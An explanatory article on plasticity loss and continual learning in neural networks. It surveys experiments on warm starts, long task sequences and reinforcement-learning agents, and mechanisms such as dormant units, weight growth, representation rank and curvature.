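# Plasticity and continual learning in neural networks: whether superhuman learning requires weights that keep changing, and what limits it

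## What are plastic weights and what is continual learning?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights, which store what the network has learned. Most AI models learn only during training, after which their developers freeze the weights and release the model. Plastic weights keep changing while the system is in use.

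Continual learning is a wider term for learning from a stream of data or tasks, with lasting updates and no final training phase. The updates can go into the weights or into text that the system writes and later rereads, so a system with frozen weights can still learn continually in this sense.

### Weights, activations and one gradient step

A network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer. Activations last only while the network processes one input, but the weights remain afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers of a network that recognises images may respond to edges and basic shapes, and the deeper ones to faces or objects. Training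 produces these detectors by adjusting the weights, without a programmer writing them.

Training needs a number for how wrong the network's output is, and this number is the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight $w$ it works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss $L$ would change if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight the opposite way:

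$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight that multiplies its input. The input is 2, the correct output is 6 and the weight is currently 1, so the network outputs 2. The squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls as the weight grows. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight becomes 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3, where the loss is zero.

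Training a large model adjusts billions of weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight by working backwards from the output, and each step uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Because the gradient reflects only the current batch, a step that helps with new data can damage what the same weights stored earlier.

### Training first, then frozen weights

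Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then adjusts the same weights for particular uses. Part of it is supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

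Once a model is deployed, its weights stop changing. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, describe this split between a phase of learning and a phase of use as nearly universal in deep learning. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights. If it remembers a user a week later, that is usually because it can consult a separate database of notes, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article from the AI news outlet Transformer. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik object to this arrangement in a March 2026 paper. According to *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* in The Indian Express, they complain that all learning happens before release and under human control, so a deployed system cannot adapt when the world differs from its training data.

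Developers revise released models, often by fine-tuning them further. But Dohare and colleagues reported that when there was a lot of new data, the most common practice was to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, because continued training tended to give the new data too much or too little influence. Continued training can work better than this suggests. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a recipe that mixes a little old data into the new and temporarily raises the learning rate. Models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters trained this way learned from new text and barely got worse on the old.

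### Learning from data that change

Ordinary training works best on stationary data, which come from a source that stays the same. Shuffled photographs are stationary because the thousandth batch is statistically similar to the first. Data are non-stationary when the source changes, as when a network sees only cats one week and only cars the next. Dohare and colleagues note that reinforcement learning produces non-stationary data even in an unchanging environment, because what the learner sees depends on its own behaviour. For example, a robot that has learned to walk encounters situations it never reached when it kept falling over.

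Researchers usually study continual learning as a sequence of tasks. In the classical formulation, as Hou and colleagues give it, the network trains on one task after another, with little or no access to earlier data, and must keep its total loss low over all the tasks so far. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) proposes a broader goal, which is to grow more competent as the world changes. Some changes bring a new domain, such as finance after biology. Others keep the task the same but change the right answer, as when a company gets a new chief executive and a model that still gives the old name becomes wrong. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) allow for this in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, where they say a continual learner should not forget unless it runs out of capacity or meets contradicting facts. It should also learn related tasks faster,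 improve on old tasks when new knowledge is relevant to them, and keep its ability to learn.

### Three places to keep what a system learns

A deployed language model has two stores of information besides its weights, the context window and external files. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, including the user's request, any instructions and documents, and the conversation so far. In-context learning means adapting to that text without changing the weights, as when a model picks up an unfamiliar format from three examples in the prompt. External files are notes, databases or code that the surrounding software saves between sessions and copies back into the context window when they seem relevant.

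Hou and colleagues compare these stores by the cost of writing to them, the reliability of recall and capacity:

| Store | Cost of an update | Recall | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Highest, since it takes training | Most stable | Grows with the size of the model |
| External files | Low | Depends on retrieving the right item | Bounded by storage and retrieval |
| Context window | Lowest | Least stable, since long texts dilute attention | Hard limit on length |

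The limit on length can be high. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens (words or fragments of words), which Transformer equates to some 25 novels. But *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) warns that models can overlook evidence that lies far back in the text. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) observes that an operator can read a memory kept in external files, correct it or hand it to another system, all of which is much harder with a fact spread across a network's weights.

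*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) draws on earlier findings that a model can easily recite a fact newly written into its weights but has more trouble combining it with other knowledge, so stable recall doesn't guarantee that the model can use what it learned. Keeping lessons in text instead of in weights doesn't prevent forgetting. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a method that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions raised its performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the method rewrote the instructions for biology.

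Hou and colleagues count a change during use as learning only if it persists. A model that spends longer on a hard question may answer it better, but the system has not learned if nothing carries over to the next question.

### Losing plasticity and forgetting

Suppose a network trains on task A, then B, then C, and a fresh network given the same amount of training would score 90% on any of them. If the experienced network reaches only 60% on C, it has lost plasticity, meaning its earlier training has made it worse at learning. It may still score 90% on A. If it instead reaches 90% on C but drops to 30% on A, it has undergone catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a network trains on something new. A network can have both problems at once, and fixing one may not help with the other.

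Forgetting and loss of plasticity also require different comparisons. To detect forgetting, a researcher compares the network's score on A right after it learned A with its score on A at the end (here, 90% and 30%). To detect a loss of plasticity, the researcher compares the network's score on C with a fresh network's score on C, because the loss can't be detected from scores on A and B.

*The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) explains that a system that stores knowledge across shared connections needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep the old, and that these needs conflict. With too much plasticity, the system constantly overwrites what it knew, and with too much stability, it cannot encode anything new. Freezing every weight is the extreme case of stability. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) cites work by Gail Carpenter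 and Stephen Grossberg from 1987 and 1988 as the source of the dilemma.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical study of simplified networks, argues that the dilemma need not hold for a network as a whole, because many settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, if a signal passes through two weights in a row, only their product matters, so 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1 and 6. Both weights can change a good deal without the network forgetting anything. A training method could look for such harmless changes, though this does not show that ordinary gradient descent will find them.

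### Two senses of plasticity

Berariu and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "unable to learn". A network may be unable to reduce its loss on new training data at all, or it may do so only slowly. It may also fit the training data perfectly but do worse than a fresh network on unseen examples. Researchers now call the ability to fit new data trainability and the ability to do well on unseen examples generalizability.

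A network can keep its trainability, the ability to fit new training data, and still become less accurate on data it has not seen. Berariu and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network learned to classify small photographs from half of the training set and then trained on all of it. It was less accurate on unseen photographs than a network trained from scratch on the full set. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) first trained networks on small or wrongly labelled samples, then on complete, clean data. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, but the poor start reduced their accuracy on unseen images. Several techniques designed to preserve trainability made the networks fit the training data faster without improving their accuracy on unseen images.

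*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no unified definition of plasticity loss, and *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) remarks that authors often mix the terms. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) define it practically, as a decline in a model's ability to improve on new data under a fixed training budget. A network that needs twice as long to reach the same result has lost plasticity by this definition. Berariu and colleagues would find no difference, because they put no limit on the number of updates when they compare networks.

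### Two ways to measure plasticity

One way to test whether a network keeps its ability to learn is to give it a long sequence of tasks and record how well it does on each new one. The tasks must be equally difficult. Otherwise, a drop in scores between the first task and the thousandth could mean either that the network has become worse at learning or that the tasks have become harder.

Dohare and colleagues dealt with this by building tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network must tell two kinds of object apart. The 1,000 kinds yield about half a million pairs, and later pairs are no harder on average. The difficulty does rise in another of their experiments, where the network starts with five kinds of object and receives five more at a time until it must choose among 100. A random guess would be right one time in five at the start and one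 time in a hundred at the end, so at each stage they compared the network with another they had trained from scratch on the same kinds of object.

The alternative is a probing task, which is never part of the main training. At intervals, the researcher copies the network, trains the copy on the probing task, records how well it learns and discards the copy. The task is the same every time, so its difficulty doesn't change. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models on eight languages in rotation and probed them with Vietnamese. If they had continued the main training from the copies, the models would have gradually learned Vietnamese, and later probes would have partly measured memory.

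What the network was trained on just before the probe can still distort the result. Training on English prepared the models for Vietnamese better than training on any other language did, and training on Japanese left them worse prepared. So when the researchers measured more often, they probed only after languages with similar effects. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) relies less on any single task because it averages over many artificial objectives, such as reproducing the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Its score measures trainability, since it reflects how closely the network can fit those targets. The ImageNet tasks use separate test photographs, so a falling score there can reflect a loss of trainability or generalisation.

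### Superhuman performance and superhuman learning

Superhuman performance means doing a fixed task better than the best humans, while superhuman learning means acquiring new skills or knowledge faster or to a greater extent than they can. For example, a chess engine with frozen weights can beat every human player for years without learning anything from the games.

High scores on hard problems are therefore evidence about performance. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of human gold medallists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Comparing learning would require giving a system and a group of strong students a subject new to all of them and following their progress. Knowing a lot does not prove that a system learns well either. An article in *Transformer* suggests that AI models may hold more raw knowledge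 than 100,000 people combined, but describes continual learning as a major advantage that people still have.

"Faster" also depends on whether we count time or examples. Within months, pretraining produces a model that can converse in many languages, which no person could learn in that time. But pretraining uses trillions of words, more than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime, so people learn faster per example. "Further" refers to where progress stops. A learner that loses its plasticity early might never reach the level of the best humans, even if it learns fast, while a slower one that keeps improving could eventually pass them.

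## How do we know that networks lose the ability to learn?

Between 2019 and 2024, several groups tested for loss of plasticity by comparing previously trained networks with newly initialized ones on tasks involving photographs, video games and simulated robots. A 2026 study questioned how well their results apply to a world that changes slowly.

### A head start that lowers accuracy

A company that receives new data every day would save a lot of computation if it could continue training yesterday's network instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019) imitated this situation in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained one network on half of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection in ten categories, and then on all of them. Continuing from earlier weights like this is known as a warm start. They trained another network on the full set from scratch. Berariu and colleagues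 later repeated the experiment. The table gives the percentage of unseen photographs that each kind of network classified correctly when trained with plain gradient descent and with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Network | Training method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | Gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| 18-layer residual network | Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
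| Three-layer network | Gradient descent | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Three-layer network | Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression | Gradient descent | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The head start lowered the accuracy of the residual network, a standard design for recognising images, by about four percentage points. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost less than one point. Its loss function has a single lowest region, so gradient descent reaches much the same solution from any starting point.

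Ash and Adams found this surprising because the first half was a random sample of the same photographs, and the warm-started network had seen everything the fresh one saw. Both residual networks fitted the training photographs as well as possible, so the warm start had reduced generalizability but not trainability. Even a few passes over the first half made generalization somewhat worse. When the photographs arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap between continued training and starting over widened as the data grew.

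The size of the gap depended on the task. With Adam, the residual network lost more than six points on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 categories, but almost nothing on an easier set of images of house numbers. Ash and Adams found some training settings that made the warm start harmless, but those networks took as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights also bore little relation to their starting weights, which suggests that the second round of training had mostly erased the first.

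These experiments left out two standard techniques, data augmentation (training on randomly flipped or cropped copies of the images) and a schedule for lowering the learning rate, so a well-tuned network might show a smaller gap. They also gave little evidence about learning a long series of different tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) notes that Berariu and colleagues later added more rounds of early training and found that accuracy fell further with each, but the drop was small and the data still came from one source.

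### Two thousand image tasks in a row

Dohare and colleagues studied a much longer training history with the two-way ImageNet tasks described earlier, such as telling cats from houses. They used a small six-layer network, training it for each task with 250 passes over 1,200 images and then testing it on 200 others. It got up to 88% right on the early tasks, but its accuracy later fell at every learning rate they tested. In their preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

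The 77% is about what a linear network achieves. A linear network computes its answer as a weighted sum of the pixels, with no hidden layers to detect edges or shapes. It cannot lose plasticity in this experiment because its only layer is the output layer, which the researchers reset before every task. After 2,000 tasks, the deep network was still learning, since it scored well above the 50% that guessing would give, but its extra layers no longer gave it an advantage over the linear network.

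With the highest of the three reported learning rates, accuracy was best on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network's. With the lower rates, accuracy rose over the first few tasks, then fell to slightly above the linear network's. The researchers ran each setting 30 times, and one of them independently reproduced the result to rule out a programming error.

Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that resetting the output layer gives the system information about when the task changes, which a real stream of data might not provide. They removed this signal in an experiment that required less computation, where the network classified handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. Accuracy again rose at first and then fell steadily. The fall was greatest in networks with 100 units per layer, but networks with 10,000 units per layer also lost some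 plasticity within 150 tasks. Plasticity also declined when the scrambling changed only once per million images.

Dohare and colleagues came closer to normal practice in the experiment where they added five categories at a time. They trained an 18-layer residual network on the CIFAR-100 photographs, using the data augmentation and learning-rate schedule that Ash and Adams had left out. After each addition, the network trained on images from all the categories so far, so forgetting cannot explain a decline. Up to about 40 categories, it did better than a network retrained from scratch. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower. The researchers compare this gap to the effect of removing batch normalization, an important technique that rescales the signals between layers.

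A little earlier training therefore helped the network, but a lot harmed it. This fits the success of fine-tuning, in which a model trained on a large dataset learns only a few more tasks. A penalty on large weights prevented the decline on ImageNet, and the network kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting little-used units, did even better.

### Agents that train on their own experience

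In reinforcement learning, networks can lose much more of their ability to learn, but the effect is harder to isolate because the learner's behaviour determines what data it gets. Dohare and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the most common reinforcement learning algorithms, to train a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to move forward quickly and efficiently. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor, so it had to relearn how to walk. It did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Better settings for Adam slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

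They then repeated the experiment with constant friction. Performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, since the robot first lost a good way of walking and then could not learn one again.

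A robot that keeps falling over also collects poor data, so its failure to learn could come from the data instead of the network. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) had already separated these explanations in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent stored its past experience in a replay buffer, which it could train on repeatedly. When the researchers made nine updates per step instead of the usual one, the agent fit its early experience too closely and performed poorly. They then gave the failed agent's buffer to a fresh network, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. This showed that the data were good enough and that the old network could no longer learn from them.

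Nikishin and colleagues call this harmful reliance on early experience the primacy bias. In a more extreme test, they updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points before letting it train normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million steps of new experience. They concede that nobody would train an agent this way in practice, but they found milder versions of the problem in ordinary training. When they periodically reset some or all of the network and kept the buffer, average scores (leaving out the best and worst quarters) rose by about 30% on simulated control tasks and 25% on Atari games. Resets made little difference to a simulated cheetah that already ran well, so the bias does not affect every task.

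Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, a strong game-playing algorithm of the time, on five Atari games in rotation, for 20 million frames at a time and without any reset. An agent that forgot each game completely but kept its plasticity would reach the same level on every visit. Rainbow learned more slowly each time it returned to a game, usually reached a lower score, and eventually showed no improvement at all. In Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much on the tenth visit as on the first, even though its loss remained large. The figure was 75% for an agent that played only Alien.

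Abbas and colleagues used an agent with resets for comparison, but instead of running it, they drew its curve by repeating Rainbow's scores from the first visit to each game. They did only five runs because some experiments took 50 days, and they say their results show that such failures can happen, not that they always will. The agent had less trouble with similar tasks. When it rotated between variants of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster on each return and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all but one variant.

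Rainbow and the agents Nikishin and colleagues studied learn off-policy, meaning they can train on data from their past behaviour, while PPO learns on-policy, from data its current behaviour produces. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested PPO on small mazes in which an agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. They trained it in ten rounds with 100 mazes at a time. Between rounds, they scrambled the pixels, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old. In each case, they compared a network that kept its weights from round to round with one that restarted from random weights.

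With scrambled pixels or replacement mazes, the continuing network earned less reward than the restarted one. When the mazes accumulated, its earlier learning helped somewhat in training, but it did worse on unseen mazes, a loss that training rewards alone would not have revealed. The new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones, so the network lost plasticity without any change in the kind of data, much as in Ash and Adams's experiment. CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, gave largely the same results.

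Juliani and Ash also trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player sees one room at a time and must find keys to reach others. The game stays the same, but an agent that explores successfully keeps reaching unfamiliar rooms. Agents trained with either of two methods for preserving plasticity earned more reward than the standard agent. This is weaker evidence, because such methods can also improve learning in other ways.

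Researchers agree more about whether networks lose the ability to learn than about why. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., October 2026) stated that many measurements correlate with the loss but that its causal mechanisms had not been clearly identified.

### Sudden and gradual change

Most experiments with a changing task make the change all at once, for example by scrambling every pixel or switching to another game. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) investigates how much of the loss of plasticity comes from this suddenness. Liu and Mou argue that real changes are often slower. For example, "sick" has come to mean "cool" as well as "ill", and people currently understand both senses.

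One of their tests has a network memorise random labels for 5,120 images of handwritten digits. Each new task gives the same images new random labels. When the labels changed suddenly, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. In the gradual version, Liu and Mou inserted 50 intermediate steps between one task and the next. As a number $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the label that the network should give changes as follows:

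$$y(\alpha) = \begin{cases} (1-2\alpha)\,y_{\text{old}} + 2\alpha\,u & \text{if } \alpha \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ (2-2\alpha)\,u + (2\alpha-1)\,y_{\text{new}} & \text{if } \alpha \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ gives the ten digits equal probability. Suppose an image's label changes from 3 to 7. A quarter of the way through the transition, the network should give 3 a probability of 55% and every other digit 5%. Halfway through, it should give every digit 10%, and after that the probability of 7 should rise to 100%. For other tasks, Liu and Mou blended the images themselves, or gradually replaced examples from the old task with examples from the new one.

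With gradual changes, accuracy on the digits stayed close to perfect, apart from a minor decline after the 35th task. With sudden changes, it dropped sharply after about 20 tasks. A single intermediate stage helped somewhat, and smaller steps helped more. Liu and Mou found the same pattern when they trained a small language model on a series of ciphers and tested it on unseen text, so gradual change protected generalizability as well as trainability. Sudden change did less harm when they scrambled the pixels of handwritten characters, and accuracy on unseen images fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks.

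Liu and Mou also offer a mathematical explanation. The loss is like a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, and training moves downhill into a valley. A sudden change of task creates a very different landscape, where the network may get stuck in a poor valley. A small change moves the valley only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. They prove this for smooth, bowl-shaped valleys, assuming that each small change turns the loss $f(x)$ for weights $x$ into $f(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ barely changes the weights.

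The proof depends heavily on this assumption. The function $f(Wx)$ has the same lowest value as $f(x)$, at a nearby point, so the theorem assumes that the next task has an equally good solution close by. The assumption also doesn't quite fit the experiment with digits, because with the usual classification loss, blurring the labels raises the lowest loss that any network can reach.

The gradual labels may also have helped because, halfway between tasks, the network trains to give all digits the same probability. This could clear the old labels before the new ones arrive, like a partial reset. But replacing old examples with new ones involves no such stage, and it also preserved plasticity in the language tasks.

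Several of the earlier results don't depend on a sudden change of task. Ash and Adams drew all their photographs from one source, and the ant-like robot's performance collapsed even when the friction stayed constant. Dohare and colleagues also tested slow change. They trained a network to predict a number from a string of bits and flipped one bit at regular intervals, so the inputs drifted over 3 million examples. The network did well at first, but its error later rose with all six activation functions (the functions that units apply to their summed inputs) they tried. With two of the most common ones, it ended up no better than a linear model.

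That network had only five hidden units and had to imitate a network with 100, so it could not represent the full solution and had to keep adjusting as the inputs changed. Liu and Mou's networks were large enough to memorise each task. Slow change may therefore harm a network's ability to learn mainly when the network has no spare capacity.

Tests with sudden changes probably exaggerate how fast a system would lose plasticity in a world that changes slowly. They are more relevant to a robot that moves to a new building or a model that switches to a different job overnight. For such switches, Liu and Mou suggest simulating a gradual transition, for example by mixing old data with the new. This requires keeping the old data, and the system starts training fully on its new task later.

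## What goes wrong inside a network that stops learning?

Networks that have lost plasticity often contain inactive units, unusually large weights or internal signals with little variety. The loss landscape around them tends to be flat in most directions, and their optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) may still use averages from an earlier task. Researchers have proposed each of these as the cause, but none explains every experimental result.

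### Dormant units

Many networks use an activation function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If $z$ is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs $x$, with weights $w$, the unit's activation is $h = \max(0, z)$, and the gradient for its weights has three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\cdot x, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial z} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z>0\\ 0 & \text{if } z<0\end{cases}$$

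If $z$ is negative for every example, the middle factor is always zero, so gradient descent doesn't change these weights. The unit's outgoing weights don't change either, since their gradient is proportional to $h$, which is also zero. The unit is dead, and it can recover only if earlier layers change enough to make $z$ positive for some example.

Dormancy is a looser criterion that also covers units with very weak activity. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units the score

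$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over the data. A unit with average activity for its layer scores 1, and a unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. For example, if the layer's average activity is 0.5 and a unit's is 0.01, the unit scores 0.02. It is dormant at a threshold of 0.025 but not at zero. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds from 0 to 0.1.

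They found that the share of dormant units rose throughout training in DQN, an algorithm that learns Atari games by predicting the future reward of each action. To find out why, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels during training. DQN's prediction targets also keep changing, because it computes them partly from its own predictions. Dormant units accumulated even when DQN learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but became fewer when the researchers fixed the targets too. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

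Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, observed how units die just after a change of labels. The network first has to become less confident in its old answers. While it does, the gradients are large and push a unit's $z$ in the same direction for all the images, so many units end up with $z$ on one side of zero. Some recover later, as the network fits the new labels and the gradients become more varied.

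Most dormant units in DQN stayed dormant. When Sokar and colleagues removed them during training, the agent played just as well, so they were contributing almost nothing, which left the network with less capacity for new learning. When the researchers trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a stronger player, that network got worse over time, while a fresh one kept improving. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy, because the old network's other weights had changed too.

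Networks can also lose plasticity without dead units. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so some gradient always gets through. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues trained networks on 1,280 handwritten digits whose labels they periodically shuffled. Networks with leaky ReLU lost plasticity, as did those with ordinary ReLU. The weight updates in the leaky ReLU networks grew over time, so the weights had not frozen.

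The dormancy score also misses some faulty units. If a ReLU unit's $z$ is positive for every example, gradients pass through it, but it only computes a weighted sum. Lyle and colleagues call this a "zombie unit", and a network with many of them can represent only simpler functions. According to work cited in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), a unit can also be slow to change if its incoming and outgoing weights are all close to zero, because the gradient for each set of weights is proportional to the other set.

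### Growing weights

Weights tend to grow during training unless something limits them. Researchers usually track this growth with the norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a network without normalization, larger weights make the output more sensitive, so a step size that was once safe can overshoot. In a network with normalization, larger weights slow learning instead.

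Layer normalization shifts and rescales the sums $z$ in a layer so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If all the layer's weights triple, the rescaling cancels the change, so the output and the loss stay the same. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the output, so the layer learns by rotating that vector.

For example, if a weight vector and its gradient both have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step has length 0.1. The gradient is at right angles to the vector, because moving along the vector would change only its length, which doesn't affect the loss. The step therefore turns the vector by about 5.7 degrees. If the vector were three times as long, the same step would turn it by only about a third of that angle. But the loss would also change only a third as fast with each weight, so the gradient would shrink to a third and the step to 0.033. The vector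 would then turn by about 0.64 degrees, roughly a ninth as far.

Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps remain about 0.1 long even though the gradient has shrunk. It therefore turns the longer vector by about 1.9 degrees, a third of the original angle. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, express this as an effective learning rate:

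$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\ \text{ for plain gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|}\ \text{ for normalized steps such as Adam's}$$

Plain gradient steps also make the problem worse. A step at right angles to a vector always lengthens it, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the effective learning rate keeps falling unless something shortens the vector again.

In one test, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels and replaced the labels 500 times. Performance on later tasks fell both with and without normalization. But when the researchers returned the normalized network's weights to their initial length after every task, it continued to learn as well as a fresh one. Shortening the weights doesn't change the network's answers, so the result is strong evidence that the weights' growth caused the decline. The researchers also found that a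 falling effective learning rate can be useful. Some game-playing agents need small steps to learn the finer details of their reward predictions, and a falling rate is harmful only if it falls too fast for the task.

The effective learning rate may also explain why some networks fit new data but generalize poorly. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer unseen ones correctly. They trained small networks on a fifth of the possible sums in addition with remainders. Almost all fitted these sums nearly perfectly, typically within a thousand steps, but answering the others required larger changes to the internal features. Raising the effective learning rate could trigger these changes at any point in training. It also improved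 generalization after a warm start, where a network already trained on old photographs may fit new ones without replacing the features it learned earlier. The increase has to be temporary, because large steps prevent fine adjustments.

The formula is exact only if the loss doesn't depend on the weights' scale. Large weights also don't always indicate lost plasticity. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels, networks with the smooth activation function tanh or with no activation function kept their plasticity even though their weights grew. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues point out that dead units can hide a real effect of large weights. If all of a network's units have died, its weights stop growing, so it may have smaller weights than a network that still learns.

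### Less variety in the representations

The activations in a network's last hidden layer are its representation of an input, and the output layer can use only the information they contain. The activations of 100 units on 1,000 images form a table with one row per image and one column per unit. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. If many units are dead or duplicate each other, the rank falls, and the network may represent two kinds of object in nearly the same way. It would then have to change its earlier layers to tell them apart.

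Since a slight difference between two columns is enough to raise the rank, researchers often use the effective rank, which gives little weight to minor differences. One version starts from the table's singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strong each independent direction is:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, though the ordinary rank is still 4.

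A network can become worse at learning when it has to produce large numbers. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to give random outputs for images of digits, with a constant added to all the outputs. The first task stayed the same throughout training, but the larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new outputs. They found that the network encodes the constant in a single direction, which becomes much larger than the others. Outputs also grow in reinforcement learning, because predicted rewards rise as an agent improves.

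Lewandowski and colleagues provide two counterexamples. In a tanh network, the rank fell but the network kept learning equally well. In leaky ReLU networks trained with a penalty that encouraged high rank, the rank rose between the fifth and tenth tasks while the error got worse. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) likewise found that encouraging high effective rank did not prevent the loss of plasticity in any of their four test environments. They conclude that low rank is one sign of a broader problem with curvature.

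### Curvature and spectral collapse

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as a weight moves. In the earlier example of a one-weight network, the loss is $(2w-6)^2$ and its curvature is 8. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6, so the error soon disappears. If the curvature were 0.008, each step would multiply the error by 0.9996, and two thirds of it would remain after 1,000 steps. Too much curvature is also a problem. With a curvature of 8, a learning rate above 0.25 would make each step overshoot so far that the error grew.

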